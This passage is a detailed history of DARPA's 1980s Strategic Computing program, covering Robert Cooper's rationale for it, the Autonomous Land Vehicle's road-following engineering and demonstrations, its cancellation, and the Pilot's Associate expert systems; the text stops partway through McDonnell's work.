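# Robert S. Cooper's Three Military AI Demonstrations: The Autonomous Land Vehicle, the Pilot's Associate and Battle Management

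## Why Cooper built the program around three applications, and what he claimed for them

Strategic Computing was a program of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) to develop machine intelligence. It ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion. Robert S. Cooper, who directed DARPA when the program began, won Congress's support for it by proposing three machines that a legislator or a general could picture: a driverless reconnaissance vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a planning system for naval commanders. DARPA called these machines applications. Each had to work as a military system and provide targets for the supporting research in chips, computer design, vision, speech, language and reasoning programs.

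Cooper held a doctorate in electrical engineering from MIT. He had managed laser and military space programs at the Pentagon, directed NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and worked for a satellite company before he took over DARPA in July 1981. He agreed to stay four years and left in July 1985. The agency was small, with 147 staff and a budget of $576 million. Its job was to develop risky ideas to the point of a convincing trial, after which the armed services or industry had to take them up, but they often declined. In *An Interview with Robert S. Cooper* (Norberg, 1993), Cooper explained that a manager who took a technical risk and failed could end his career, and that managers of weapons programs therefore had strong reason to choose old technology.

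In 1983, much new computing technology was still in the laboratory. According to DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan that launched the program, the most powerful conventional computers executed 30 to 40 million instructions a second. Designers hoped to build much faster machines by running many processors in parallel. Artificial intelligence researchers had programs that handled some speech and some images, but told Cooper they lacked computing power. He was inclined to believe that DARPA could supply it, because at Goddard he had backed an early machine with many processors and had seen its designers make quick progress. In October 1981, Japan had announced a ten-year "Fifth Generation" program to build intelligent computers, and Congress was alarmed.

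### The quarrel with Kahn

Robert Kahn had run DARPA's computing office, the Information Processing Techniques Office, since 1979. In the fall of 1981 he proposed a large new investment in three fields he considered ripe: microelectronics, computer architecture and artificial intelligence. Kahn called this general research the technology base. He was confident that military uses would follow from it, but he thought nobody could predict which uses, or when, because researchers choose each step based on what they have just found. He liked to compare the work to the Lewis and Clark expedition, which would have been unnecessary if anyone could have described in advance what the explorers would find.

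Cooper shared Kahn's aims but thought Kahn's argument could not be sold to Congress. If DARPA asked for $700 million, a member of Congress would want to know what the country would get that it would not get for $600 million, and "technology base" did not answer that question. DARPA could instead promise a pilot's assistant by a stated year, with milestones that would let outsiders check whether the work was on schedule. Cooper also believed that a demanding application draws research forward, an idea known as technology pull. Kahn's approach was technology push, which funds the research first and expects the uses to come later.

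Cooper also had a tactical reason. He told Norberg that Congress had refused to increase DARPA's basic research budget two years running, and that companies such as IBM and Cray did not want the agency influencing computer design. He therefore wanted a "big high visibility program" with specific objectives, funded under a development budget heading, from which he could "skim off" money for basic research without anyone noticing. He recalled that university researchers disliked the specific objectives but accepted them for the money.

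Cooper was probably right about how to get a program approved, but Kahn was partly addressing a different question, which was how to run one. Kahn worried that a team committed to a fixed product and a fixed date would spend its money on staying on schedule and pass over better results outside its plan. Cooper's argument for milestones did not remove that danger.

### From the first draft to the October plan

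Kahn wrote the first draft in September 1982 and called it "A Defense Program in Supercomputation from Microelectronics to Artificial Intelligence for the 1990's". He proposed a six-year program costing between $648 million and $730 million. He classed artificial intelligence under "generic applications", meaning software for speech, planning and the like that any user could adapt. A pilot's assistant appeared only in a list of specific products that might come afterward, and Kahn expected at most one or two of those to make headway within the six years. Cooper then sounded out members of Congress and their staff in private. They were friendly and advised him to come back with a clear, hard-hitting proposal.

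The draft of May 1983, "Strategic Computing and Survivability", came much closer to what Cooper wanted. Kahn now described a ten-year engineering program in two phases, with the Soviet Union instead of Japan as the rival. He named three military products: a pilot's assistant, a battle management system and an autonomous underwater vehicle. But he allotted applications only $130.5 million of the $689 million for the first phase, and his diagram of the program placed them below his own larger goals, a new class of computers and a strong technology base.

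Cooper was still dissatisfied. Late in the summer of 1983, while Kahn was in the hospital, he assigned the rewrite to Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had just joined DARPA from Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. Conway took a group, mostly from Kahn's office, to the Virginia premises of BDM, a support contractor. They narrowed the research, strengthened the military applications and made the prose livelier. They also replaced the underwater vehicle with a land vehicle. When Kahn returned, he found the document "punchy" and "inflammatory". He agreed to supply the timelines that Cooper wanted, using forecasts from specialists around the country, on condition that neither his name nor Conway's appear on the document.

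DARPA issued the plan on 28 October 1983. Much of its research program was Kahn's, Conway's group wrote most of the text, and the strategy was Cooper's. Cooper remembered the authorship somewhat differently. He told Norberg that he had demanded application projects from Kahn and never got them, and that Conway and Charles Buffalano, a former Goddard colleague who later became his deputy, had defined them with BDM's help. That account gives Kahn too little credit, since his May draft already had three applications. In any case, Cooper did not write the plan, so its phrases are not quotations from him.

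DARPA gave eight grounds for its choice of applications. A machine had to add substantially to defense in combat as it might look by the time the services could buy the system. It had to require an "aggressive but feasible" level of ability from the research, produce new engineering knowledge, and test the technology at realistic scale, since methods that work in a laboratory can fail on larger problems. It also had to serve as a stable, working test bed on which researchers could try new components. DARPA preferred projects that could borrow equipment and experienced staff from an existing military program, and it wanted all three services involved and a good prospect of handing the technology over to them. None of the eight grounds required that a service had asked for the machine. DARPA reserved the right to go back to an underwater vehicle, or to replace naval battle management with a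 version for land combat.

The plan was for each application to drive research on a different part of the technology base: vision for the vehicle, speech for the pilot's assistant, and natural language for battle management. All three would also drive work on reasoning programs. The weak point was timing, because the people building the applications had to design around components that did not exist yet. A July 1983 version of the plan had stated that success depended on "technological breakthroughs". Kahn's influence survives in a caution that the timelines were not a closed schedule of the kind engineers use to build a known product.

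The budget supports Cooper's account of his tactics. DARPA planned to spend $50 million in fiscal year 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986. Applications were to get $6 million, $15 million and $27 million of this, about 16 percent over the three years. The technology base was to get 54 percent, and most of the rest was for shared equipment and services. DARPA expected spending on applications to rise rapidly in the late 1980s, but at the start the three machines justified a program that spent most of its money on what Kahn had wanted all along.

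Cooper also kept the two sides apart in the organization. In November 1984 he created an Engineering Applications Office under Clinton Kelly, the manager of the land vehicle program, while Kahn's office kept most of the technology base. As a result, the people who were supposed to pull the research forward worked in a different office from the people doing it.

### A radar that could not adapt

The plan's argument for intelligent machines begins with a radar failure that DARPA said occurred in a recent conflict. One side had a computer-controlled radar that was supposed to follow aircraft through any maneuver. The other side owned the same radar and had worked out how to beat it. Its aircraft approached in groups of four and split off in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar swung about the midpoint of the group until it had lost all four. The remedy was logically simple,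 but the soldiers operating the radar had no way to add it to the machine. Programmers at home had to recreate the situation, write and test new software, and have it flown to the radar sites, which took several days even as a crash effort.

DARPA concluded that computers with fixed logic are of limited use against an enemy who changes tactics, and it preferred to solve this with expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to reach conclusions or recommend actions. The rules are stored separately from the code that applies them, so a person can add or change a rule without rewriting the program. A radar program might have a rule that if a single track returns several echoes, and the echoes are moving apart, it should open a separate track for each echo. When the four aircraft split, the program compares the conditions of its rules with the current facts,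 finds that both conditions of this rule are true, and fires the rule, opening four tracks. The four tracks are new facts that may satisfy the conditions of another rule, such as one that ranks aircraft by threat.

DARPA estimated that firing a single rule could take tens of thousands of computer instructions, and that expert systems of the day held about 2,000 rules and fired 50 to 100 of them a second. The land vehicle alone would need 7,000 firings a second.

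The radar story shows the value of a machine that people in the field can correct quickly, which is a more modest claim than the one DARPA based on it. An expert system can be corrected this way if somebody has understood the new tactic and can state a rule for it. A machine that detects the tactic and works out the rule itself is much harder to build, and nothing in the story suggests that adding more rules would produce one.

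### Three degrees of authority

The land vehicle had the most autonomy of the three applications. A person would give it a destination, limits on its route and a task such as reconnaissance. The vehicle would then plan its route, revise it using data from its own sensors, identify objects in the target area and report back. DARPA's ambitions for such machines went well beyond scouting. The plan's opening page raises the prospect of "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" that could carry out "far-ranging reconnaissance and attack missions", and it lists weapons delivery among the jobs for a land vehicle.

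The pilot's assistant, which DARPA named the Pilot's Associate, would start an action by itself only if the pilot had arranged this beforehand. In DARPA's example, if a wing were damaged in combat, the associate would adjust the aircraft's controls to a sensitivity the pilot had chosen earlier. It would otherwise do routine chores and watch for faint signs of an approaching malfunction, so that the pilot could attend to tactics. Every independent action would therefore rest on a decision the pilot had already made, but nobody would review the action when the machine took it.

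The naval system would assemble a picture of the battle area, rank hypotheses about what the enemy intended, propose courses of action, simulate each one and explain how they compared. The commander would then choose one, and the program would write and distribute the operation plan and check events against the simulation. A commander in this position makes the final choice, but from a list the program has drawn up, and under pressure may find it hard to think of a course that is missing from it. DARPA also expected the system to modify its own rules after each phase of a battle. This was the plan's most ambitious claim about adaptation, although the naval system had the least authority to act of the three applications.

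### What Cooper told Congress

In June 1983, Cooper argued for a different type of computer before the House Committee on Science and Technology. He testified that existing supercomputers did long numerical calculations, mostly for scientists, and that the military had little use for them. DARPA wanted machines for symbolic processing, which manipulate statements, rules and descriptions, and he said these would finally realize the potential of artificial intelligence. The sentence about autonomous attack vehicles comes from the plan, which DARPA published four months later.

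Cooper met little resistance. When he asked the House Armed Services Committee for the first $50 million in April 1983, Anthony Battista, a senior member of its staff, complained that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat and urged the agency to spend substantially more. Cooper had visited Japan and come home thinking that its Fifth Generation program was no great danger. He admitted in 1994 that he had still used the Japanese threat "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. President Reagan signed the appropriation on 8 December 1983.

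That admission is a reason to read Cooper's testimony as advocacy. His account of gallium arsenide, a radiation-resistant material for chips that the 1983 plan had counted on, is another. In 1984 DARPA gave up its gallium arsenide work to the new missile defense program. Cooper told Congress that this was "one of the most spectacular transitions of technology in DARPA history", but later said he regretted it.

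### Objections and replies

The most persistent critics were the Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that grew out of an electronic discussion at Xerox's Palo Alto center and incorporated in March 1983. They argued that because the applications drove the program, a researcher working on chips or theories of language would be helping to build autonomous weapons. They warned that a reconnaissance vehicle could easily become a robot tank, and asked who would write its rules of engagement and how it would recognize friendly troops, or women and children in its path.

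One reply was that the vehicle's mission was reconnaissance, which was weak given what DARPA had published about attack missions and weapons delivery. The plan acknowledges part of the difficulty, noting that commanders worried about how autonomous systems would behave as peace turned to war and the rules of engagement changed quickly, but it offers no solution beyond better computers. Severo Ornstein and two colleagues made the critics' case in *Communications of the ACM* in February 1985, Cooper answered in the March issue, and the critics returned to the argument in August. Most computer scientists were content to take the funding, and the group's opposition raised the program's standing at the Pentagon.

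The critics also suspected that Strategic Computing was a cover for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defense program that Reagan had announced on 23 March 1983. DARPA first described Strategic Computing to Congress three weeks after his speech, and Cooper claimed to have named both programs. The critics argued that nobody could write error-free software for such a complex defense, and that an error might start a nuclear war. William Perry, a future secretary of defense, and Duane Adams, Kahn's deputy, disputed the claim about software in an analysis for the Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's panel of outside advisers.

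Senators Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden pressed Cooper on the same subject at a Senate Committee on Foreign Relations hearing on 25 April 1984, published as *Strategic defense and anti-satellite weapons* (1984). They asked how long the United States would have to decide whether to fire weapons that would strike Soviet missiles while their engines were still burning, and whether anyone could reach the president in that time. Cooper dismissed the question as hypothetical, called Tsongas's argument spurious and accused Biden of turning the hearing into a "carnival". Biden replied that he did not want the program "in the hands of a man like you".

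DARPA had already come close to a better answer in its 1983 plan, where it cited missile defense as an extreme case in which events would move so fast that "almost complete reliance" on automated systems was likely. Cooper was also defending a project that he privately doubted. He and his superior, Richard DeLauer, thought that missile defense would not work and would drain money from better programs. Cooper said in 1994 that its technologies "were not going to be successful in my lifetime", and that he had moved as many of them as he could out of DARPA. He was speaking in hindsight, but the transfers did take place, and by his account they were partly meant to get rid of expensive commitments.

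In January 1983, DeLauer commissioned a Defense Science Board study, funded from Cooper's budget and chaired by the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. The board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984) endorsed the program's design. Its task force judged DARPA "absolutely right" to use three specific problems to force the technology forward and to measure it. But its members could not agree on whether autonomous vehicles would be useful in combat or how soon any of the applications would arrive.

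Two of them dissented more sharply, in letters to Lederberg. Robert Everett, the president of the Mitre Corporation, had helped build the computers of the American air defense system. He wrote that the military needed "much better understanding of the problems we are trying to solve" more than it needed computing power. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, objected that the plan "overemphasizes the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the doable". He feared that a generation of young scientists would waste its effort on problems that were not ready to be solved. Brooks recommended powerful microcomputers instead, which the commercial market was already improving. Private spending on small computers later far exceeded DARPA's billion dollars. By the time the board reported, in December 1984, Strategic Computing was a year old and the letters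 had little chance of changing it.

The Defense Science Board estimated that a typical laboratory demonstration used about 100 rules and could take a day to respond, while a system on which lives depended would need about 10,000 rules and have to respond within a second. Faster computers would help with the response time, but the rules had to come from a detailed study of how experts do their work. The board warned that collecting them might cost more than everything else put together.

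## The Autonomous Land Vehicle

The managers of Strategic Computing considered the land vehicle the hardest of the three applications. DARPA wanted it to travel up to 50 km cross-country at up to 60 km/h, fix its position from landmarks, and identify targets when it arrived. DARPA's planners scaled up from laboratory experiments to estimate the computing required. The navigation software would need about 6,500 rules and would have to fire them roughly 100 times faster than existing expert systems did. The vision software would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, at least 250 times what the most powerful conventional computers could execute. The computers also had to take up no more than 15 cubic feet, weigh no more than 500 pounds, and draw less than a kilowatt.

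These estimates were rough. Elsewhere in the plan, DARPA put the long-range requirement for vision at 1 trillion operations a second, which is 10 to 100 times higher. The planners' evidence included a university robot that drove down corridors and needed 15 minutes of computing for each meter. A vehicle moving at 60 km/h covers a meter in 0.06 seconds, so the robot's software would have had to run 15,000 times faster, and a corridor is much simpler than open country.

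Clinton Kelly, who managed the project, deliberately set an ambitious schedule. He and Ronald Ohlander, who managed artificial intelligence research in Kahn's office, asked vision researchers what they could achieve and by when. Kelly thought their answers were too cautious and added about 20 percent. The researchers objected, and the two sides settled on dates that Kelly still thought were too easy and the researchers thought were too hard.

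In August 1984 DARPA gave the main contract, worth $10.6 million over 42 months, to Martin Marietta, an aerospace company with a test site near Denver. The University of Maryland supplied the first vision software, while Hughes and a smaller company, Advanced Decision Systems, worked on route planning. Martin's engineers assembled an eight-wheeled diesel vehicle, 14 feet long and 10 feet high, with racks of computers and an air conditioner inside a fiberglass shell. Ohlander ran a separate vision research program that was meant to supply better software later. But because the paperwork was slow, MIT did not receive its vision contract until August 1985, three months after the vehicle's first demonstration.

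### From camera image to steering

The vehicle's first task was to follow a paved road. *The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) Preliminary Road-Following Demonstration* (Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues, 1985) describes how Martin's engineers did it. A color video camera took a picture of the road ahead. The software combined the red, green and blue parts of the picture in proportions that made the road stand out, blurred the result to hide the texture of the pavement, and applied a threshold that divided the picture into road and everything else. This method works if the road has a fairly uniform color. The software then traced the boundary of the road region to find the road's left and right edges.

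The edges were still only lines in a flat picture. To place them on the ground, the software assumed that the nearest visible stretch of road, 15 to 20 feet ahead, lay in the same plane as the vehicle. For each stretch beyond that, it assumed that the two edges were parallel and worked out the slope of the road from the position of the vanishing point, where parallel lines appear to meet in a picture. The software then produced a "scene model", a list of points along the center of the road in three dimensions. Each point had a confidence score of up to 100, based on how well the computed width of the road matched its known width.

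The software then checked the new scene model against the path it had calculated from earlier images. For each point, it multiplied the distance from the old path in meters by the point's confidence score and divided by 140 to get a penalty, capped at 1. It scored the whole model by multiplying the average confidence by 1 minus the average penalty, and discarded any model that scored below 50. For example, if every new point had a confidence of 80 and lay 0.35 meters from the old path, the penalty would be 0.2 and the score 64, so the software would keep the model. At 0.7 meters, the penalty would be 0.4 and the score 48, so the software would discard it.

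The software used an accepted model to calculate a smooth curve for the vehicle to follow. A control program compared the vehicle's position and heading with this curve 25 times a second and corrected the steering. The vehicle needed a curve because image processing was about a thousand times too slow to control the steering directly. It drove along one curve while the computers worked on the next.

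This arrangement limited the vehicle's speed. Each curve had to last through two rounds of image processing, so its length had to exceed 2*vT*, where *v* is the speed and *T* is the time needed to process one image. The expected sideways error was 0.3 meters plus 0.02 meters for every meter of curve, and the engineers allowed an error of 0.5 meters, so a curve could be at most 10 meters long. At the planned 5 km/h, or 1.4 meters a second, *T* therefore had to be less than 3.6 seconds, and Martin's engineers set the software to produce a scene model every 2.4 seconds. At 60 km/h, *T* would have to be less than 0.3 seconds.

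Martin also surveyed the test track to within 15 cm and stored a map of its centerline. When the vision software failed, the navigation software could use points from the map instead, and the rules of the first demonstration allowed this for up to a quarter of the distance. The map could not have fully replaced the camera, because the vehicle's position readings drifted by about 2 meters per kilometer and it had only 1.5 meters to spare on each side of the road. The software therefore used the road edges in the camera images to correct the vehicle's position on the map. In later demonstrations, Martin used a map of the road network for planning rather than as a substitute for vision.

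For the second demonstration, the engineers added an experimental laser range finder. A rotating mirror swept a laser beam over the ground ahead, and the instrument calculated distances from the reflected light. This gave the software direct measurements of the ground's shape, which it otherwise had to infer from the camera picture. The engineers wanted the range finder to detect obstacles and found that it could also locate the edges of the road. Its narrow field of view and limited accuracy made it less useful at higher speeds, when the software had to detect obstacles farther away.

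### Shadows, dirt and low sun

The vision software worked well on some days and badly on others, and the engineers traced most of the trouble to light and color. Turk, Morgenthaler and colleagues (1987), in *Video Road-Following for the Autonomous Land Vehicle*, explain that the pavement at the test site was bluish and the dirt beside it reddish, so subtracting the blue part of the picture from the red part separated the two. The software set its threshold by sampling an area of the picture assumed to contain only road. If that area included a shadow, a pothole or a patch of new tarmac, the threshold was wrong. The software also labeled shaded ground beside the road as road, because its color values fell on the same side of the threshold as pavement. Dirt that heavy vehicles had tracked onto the pavement looked like the shoulder. In autumn, the low sun glittered on polished pebbles in the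 road surface.

As a partial remedy, the engineers used the road's position in the previous image to predict where to sample in the next one. They also tried correcting each pixel's color for its brightness, so that sunlit and shaded pavement would look alike. The correction worked well in bright sun with strong shadows, but simply subtracting blue from red remained the most dependable method overall.

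Hills and curves were another difficulty. Maryland's original vanishing-point method had worked in the laboratory, but on the road a ragged edge could produce a scene model in which the road folded back over the vehicle. Martin replaced it with a faster method that assumed flat ground, but this misplaced the road's edges on slopes and whenever the vehicle rocked on its suspension. A third method, which assumed a constant road width, handled gentle hills but failed on banked curves and at intersections. Maryland had a fourth method that dealt with curves, but it ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

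Faster computers would have made the fourth method usable, which supports what researchers had told Cooper about their lack of computing power. But much of the trouble arose because each method relied on an assumption about roads or light that was sometimes false, and nobody had a general way for the software to select the assumption that suited the scene.

### The demonstrations

On its first public run, in May 1985, the vehicle covered 1,016 meters in 1,060 seconds. Its average speed of 3.5 km/h was slower than a normal walk and about 70 percent of the planned 5 km/h. It drove 870 meters of the course, or 86 percent, under visual control, above the required 75 percent. The low speed is consistent with the slow output of the vision software. The computers produced 238 scene models, or one every 4.5 seconds, and the engineers' formula gives a maximum speed of only about 4 km/h at that rate.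 DARPA claimed that the vehicle had gone 100 times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle.

The later road demonstrations were harder. The 1985 and 1986 targets in this table come from the schedule that Lowrie and colleagues published, and the 1986 results come from Turk and colleagues.

| Date | Course and conditions | Speed | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | 1,016 m of paved road; stored map allowed for a quarter of the distance | 3.5 km/h on average | 1 km at 5 km/h |
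| November 1985 | Straight road, a sharp curve and a T-intersection, then a turn on the spot and the same course back; no steering from the stored map | Required: up to 10 km/h on straights, 3 km/h in the curve | 5 km at 10 km/h |
| June 1986 | 4.5 km of paved road with varied surfaces and a turn that was almost a hairpin | Up to 10 km/h | 20 km at 20 km/h during 1986, with intersections and obstacles |
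| October 1986 | Obstacles on the road | Up to 20 km/h, on a clear stretch only | Same as June |
| November 1987 | Road with plastic trash cans as obstacles | 14 km/h on average, 20 km/h at most, up to 8 km/h around the cans | 10 km/h on average, 20 km/h at most |

The vehicle improved quickly, but Martin's engineers reached the top speed for 1986 only on a clear stretch of road, and the vehicle's longest run that year was less than a quarter of the planned distance. It also behaved erratically in November 1985, when its software had grown to at least 25,000 lines running on ten processors.

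The most impressive result came in the summer of 1987, when a team from Hughes brought its own planning and obstacle-avoidance software to Denver. The vehicle left the road and drove around gullies, bushes, rock outcrops and steep slopes. *Autonomous cross-country navigation with the ALV* (Daily, Harris and colleagues, 1988) reports that this was the first time a robotic vehicle had driven itself across country using both a map and sensors. In the two main experiments, the vehicle avoided both mapped and unmapped obstacles. *Autonomous cross-country navigation* (Olin and Tseng, 1991) describes software that planned a preferred route from digital maps and then controlled the vehicle continuously across natural terrain.

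Here the vehicle came closest to the machine described in the 1983 plan, because the software chose a route and changed course when the sensors detected something unexpected. But Martin's goal for cross-country driving in 1987 was only 10 km at 5 km/h, a fifth of the distance and a twelfth of the speed that DARPA had described. None of the demonstrations included a reconnaissance task, and DARPA dropped the goal of reconnaissance in a changing environment when it revised its research plan in 1987.

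One published figure for the vehicle's mileage, 100,000 miles by April 1986, cannot be right. The vehicle would have needed 22 months of nonstop driving at 10 km/h, its top speed in the demonstration that June, and Martin had held the contract for only 20 months by then. The company ran more than 400 tests in the two months before the June demonstration, which would total about 1,100 miles if each had covered the full 4.5 km. The true mileage by April was probably a few thousand at most.

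### How the schedule displaced research

Martin's vehicle was also meant to be a test bed for Ohlander's researchers. Lowrie and colleagues expected outside experiments to lead naturally to the design of each new demonstration system. They warned that unless research concentrated on long-range problems, the program would become "shortsighted" and lack the technology for the later demonstrations.

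DARPA then made this harder by adding demonstrations. One was the run of May 1985, six months before the date originally planned for the first demonstration. From December 1985, Martin also had to prepare an annual preview of its technology. Kelly invited the press to watch the vehicle, so a failure would have been public. The engineers had little time for experimental software that might not help them pass the next test. They chose the flat-ground method even though they knew its faults, and Advanced Decision Systems wrote obstacle-avoidance software so specialized for roads that the company could not test it in a parking lot.

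Practical obstacles made the test bed even less useful. Most of the researchers worked far from Denver, Martin's computers did not run Unix, the operating system universities used, and the company had no connection to the ARPANET, the research network that researchers could have used to send their programs. The emphasis on speed also ruled out experiments best done with a slow vehicle, such as comparing ways to separate road from background.

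### NavLab

Ohlander had expected this conflict, and from the beginning he had paid for a smaller test vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Researchers first used an existing six-wheeled robot. In Schenley Park, near the campus, its software sometimes mistook tree trunks for roads because both had straight, sharp edges, and they had to mark the pavement with masking tape. In May 1985 they proposed a larger vehicle, which became NavLab, short for Navigation Laboratory. It was a converted Chevrolet van with room for computers and the graduate students who programmed them. Kelly resisted the plan, partly because a second vehicle might take money from his own. Carnegie Mellon had offered to build two vans for less than $1.2 million, but budget cuts in 1986 left it with one.

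In its first tests that year NavLab moved at 10 centimeters a second, about a tenth of the average speed of Martin's first demonstration. Moving slowly gave the researchers time to try riskier methods, and a failure did little harm because no reporters were watching. The van's vision, mapping and planning programs ran side by side and exchanged data through a shared "whiteboard", so the researchers could replace one program without rewriting the others. By November 1986 NavLab could follow the paths in Schenley Park.

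Carnegie Mellon also agreed to combine the other vision contractors' work into a single system that Martin could use, but this largely failed. Software from other laboratories was hard to connect and often did not work outdoors, and the university's researchers found it easier to write their own. The demonstration schedule was therefore only part of the reason that research did not reach Martin's vehicle.

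### Cancellation

On 6 November 1987, the day after the vehicle's successful road demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers met in Denver to decide what to do next. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher from Carnegie Mellon, praised Martin's work but called the program "too much demo-driven". He said the demonstration requirements had no connection to the state of the research, and that Martin spent much of its effort "shopping" for existing techniques to put together for a show. Kanade was not a neutral judge, since his university had the rival vehicle, but Martin's choice of software supports his criticism. Lowrie and colleagues had themselves written that the first two demonstrations required no major breakthroughs.

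The vehicle also made good sense as technology pull. It made researchers confront dirt, glare and potholes that they could ignore in a laboratory, and Turk and colleagues thought that a failed test often taught them more than a successful one. Martin's relations with the universities improved as its engineers discovered how difficult their task was. In 1986 the company received path-planning and obstacle-detection software from Carnegie Mellon, and in 1987 it installed the Warp, a parallel computer that the university had developed under Strategic Computing. Martin also rebuilt the vehicle's software so that outsiders could replace parts of it more easily. The Hughes run took place that summer. Technology pull seems to have started working once new technology was available, two years after the demonstrations began.

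DARPA accepted the criticism. It dropped the milestones, stopped developing the vehicle and told Martin to maintain it as a test bed for the researchers. Few of them came, and those who did mostly wanted to record sensor images to study at home. The first phase had cost more than $13 million, and the test bed alone would cost another $3 million to $4 million a year.

Critics of Strategic Computing had feared that the vehicle would become a robot tank, but the Army, which might have rescued the project, had no requirement for robotic combat vehicles. One officer complained that the vehicle would be an easy target because it was huge, slow and painted white. He had misunderstood the purpose of a test vehicle, but his reaction shows how little DARPA had done to involve the Army, which was supposed to adopt the technology. DARPA canceled the program in April 1988, days after Kelly left the agency,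 and Martin stopped work that winter.

Carnegie Mellon continued to work on autonomous driving, and in *ALVINN*, Pomerleau (1989) used a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to follow roads, although Strategic Computing had discounted that technique. In the 1990s NavLab II, a converted army truck, used neural networks to drive at up to 100 km/h on highways. *A System for Autonomous Cross Country Navigation* describes 300-meter runs by the same vehicle over rough ground. In 2005 five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile DARPA race in the desert, and by 2025 the company Waymo was carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities.

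## The Pilot's Associate

The Pilot's Associate had a willing customer in the Air Force, while the land vehicle never found one. The Air Force was already setting up laboratories to apply artificial intelligence to its own work, and its engineers at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio did most of the planning, with little direction from DARPA.

The Pilot's Associate was meant to help fighter pilots who, according to the 1983 plan, regularly received more data and messages than they could absorb and had to make life-or-death decisions from them. Dozens of switches, buttons and knobs covered their control handles. DARPA accepted that each of an aircraft's hundreds of components had a legitimate purpose, but thought engineers had become much better at building components than at connecting them to a pilot.

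DARPA stressed that the associate would complement the pilot, who would train it to respond in certain ways and do particular jobs. In the plan's only example of training, which involved a damaged wing, the pilot gave the associate standing instructions. The associate would also come with general knowledge of the aircraft, the enemy and the tactics of experienced pilots, which was supposed to help a novice on the first day of combat. Associates would automatically share some of what they had "learned" with one another, though DARPA did not explain who would check a lesson before other aircraft received it.

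DARPA estimated that just monitoring an aircraft's power, electrical and hydraulic systems could take several thousand rules, more than a typical expert system of the time contained. The computers would have to process the rules perhaps 100 times faster than existing machines and eventually fit inside a fighter.

### Five expert systems

The plan left the design vague, so DARPA paid Perceptronics, a research company, and several other contractors to work it out. They divided the associate into five expert systems, which Captain Sheila Banks and Major Carl Lizza, the chief engineer and program manager at Wright-Patterson, described in *Pilot's Associate* (1991), an article for engineers. Two of the systems were assessors. System status tracked the condition of the aircraft, and situation assessment tracked the world outside it. Two were planners. The tactics planner responded to immediate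 threats, and the mission planner worked out how those threats affected the plan the pilot had been given before takeoff. The fifth, the pilot-vehicle interface, connected the other four to the pilot.

The parts had to work together to handle a problem such as a stuck fuel valve. System status would have to detect the fault and calculate how much fuel the engines could still use. With less fuel, the aircraft might no longer be able to complete its route and get home, so the mission planner would look for a shorter one. It would need information from situation assessment about which routes passed near enemy aircraft or missiles. If an enemy fired during the detour, the tactics planner would propose an evasive maneuver, and the interface would have to choose whether to show the pilot the new route, the fuel warning or the missile warning first.

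In February 1986, DARPA awarded $13.2 million to a team led by Lockheed for work on air-to-air combat, and $8.8 million to a team led by McDonnell Aircraft for work on attacks against ground targets. Both companies agreed to pay half the cost because they hoped the experience would help them win the far larger contract for the Air Force's next fighter. The Air Force gave them few detailed requirements, and one of its scientists recalled the statement of work as "an almost philosophical document". The teams could therefore change direction as they learned, but their only firm standard of success was a combat test that the 1983 plan had promised for the end of the program.

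### Lockheed's demonstrations

Lockheed showed its first version of the Pilot's Associate in a cockpit simulator in March 1988. The Good Science Project, a science policy group that has published a history of the three applications, reports that the software identified and dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan as conditions changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. The software needed 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight, so it was six times too slow to use in the air.

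The managers did not consider this a failure. Much of the software was not yet running on the fastest machines available, and the managers expected to move it to parallel computers from DARPA's research program in about 1990. The Air Force was pleased enough to aim to have a version within three years that could help fly real missions. In November 1989, Lockheed gave a second demonstration, in which the associate reasoned from less perfect sensor data. The engineers had rewritten some of its programs in faster languages and moved some of the expert systems to newer machines.

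A harder problem appeared when Lockheed's team put the five expert systems together. Each had its own objective, and they sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. For example, a tactics planner might recommend a violent turn at full power while a mission planner recommended saving fuel. Each recommendation could be correct under its own program's rules. Adding more rules to either program would not resolve the conflict, because the right choice depended on what the pilot was trying to do.

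Lockheed's solution was the plan and goal graph, a diagram stored in the software that linked the pilot's possible goals to ways of achieving them. A broad goal, such as surviving the mission, branched into several plans, each plan into smaller goals, and so on down to actions in the cockpit. The software interpreted an action by searching upward for a plan and a goal that would explain it. If the pilot turned sharply off the planned route just after a missile warning, the turn would fit a plan for evading the missile, which served the goal of survival. The associate could then prioritize advice about evasion and hold back advice about returning to the route.

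The graph gave the five programs a common estimate of the pilot's intentions, which made their advice more coherent. But a turn that fit one plan might also be the start of an attack, and an unusual maneuver might match no plan in the graph. A French engineer raised a similar point at a NATO symposium in Lisbon in May 1991, when he asked about the pilot's creativity. The Air Force answered that the pilot was in charge, and that an associate that had lost track should "remain quiet and non-intrusive" until it caught up. To do that, the associate would first have to detect that it was lost. Its silence would avoid distracting the pilot, but the pilot would lose its help in some of the most confusing moments of a fight.

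### McDonnell's slower start

Lizza, Banks and their colleague Michael Whelan gave a frank account of McDonnell's work in the symposium's proceedings, *Machine Intelligence for Aerospace Electronic Systems* (1991), published by AGARD, NATO's advisory group on aerospace research. McDonnell's engineers had taken technology pull literally and designed their software for a massively parallel computer that did not yet exist. Studies had found that 70 to 90 percent of the work in a rule-based system consisted of matching facts against the conditions of rules, which many processors could do at once. The engineers therefore broke the associate's knowledge into very small rules, each able to take only one action.

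The engineers then had to run these rules on seven ordinary machines with no shared memory. The flight simulator advanced by one tick, each expert system did its work, and the software copied every change to all the other systems before the next tick could begin. In June 1988, one minute of simulated flight took two hours. At that rate, Lockheed's half-hour flight would have taken 60 hours. Only one of the mission's six planned segments ran on fully integrated software, and the engineers found it almost impossible to test anything.

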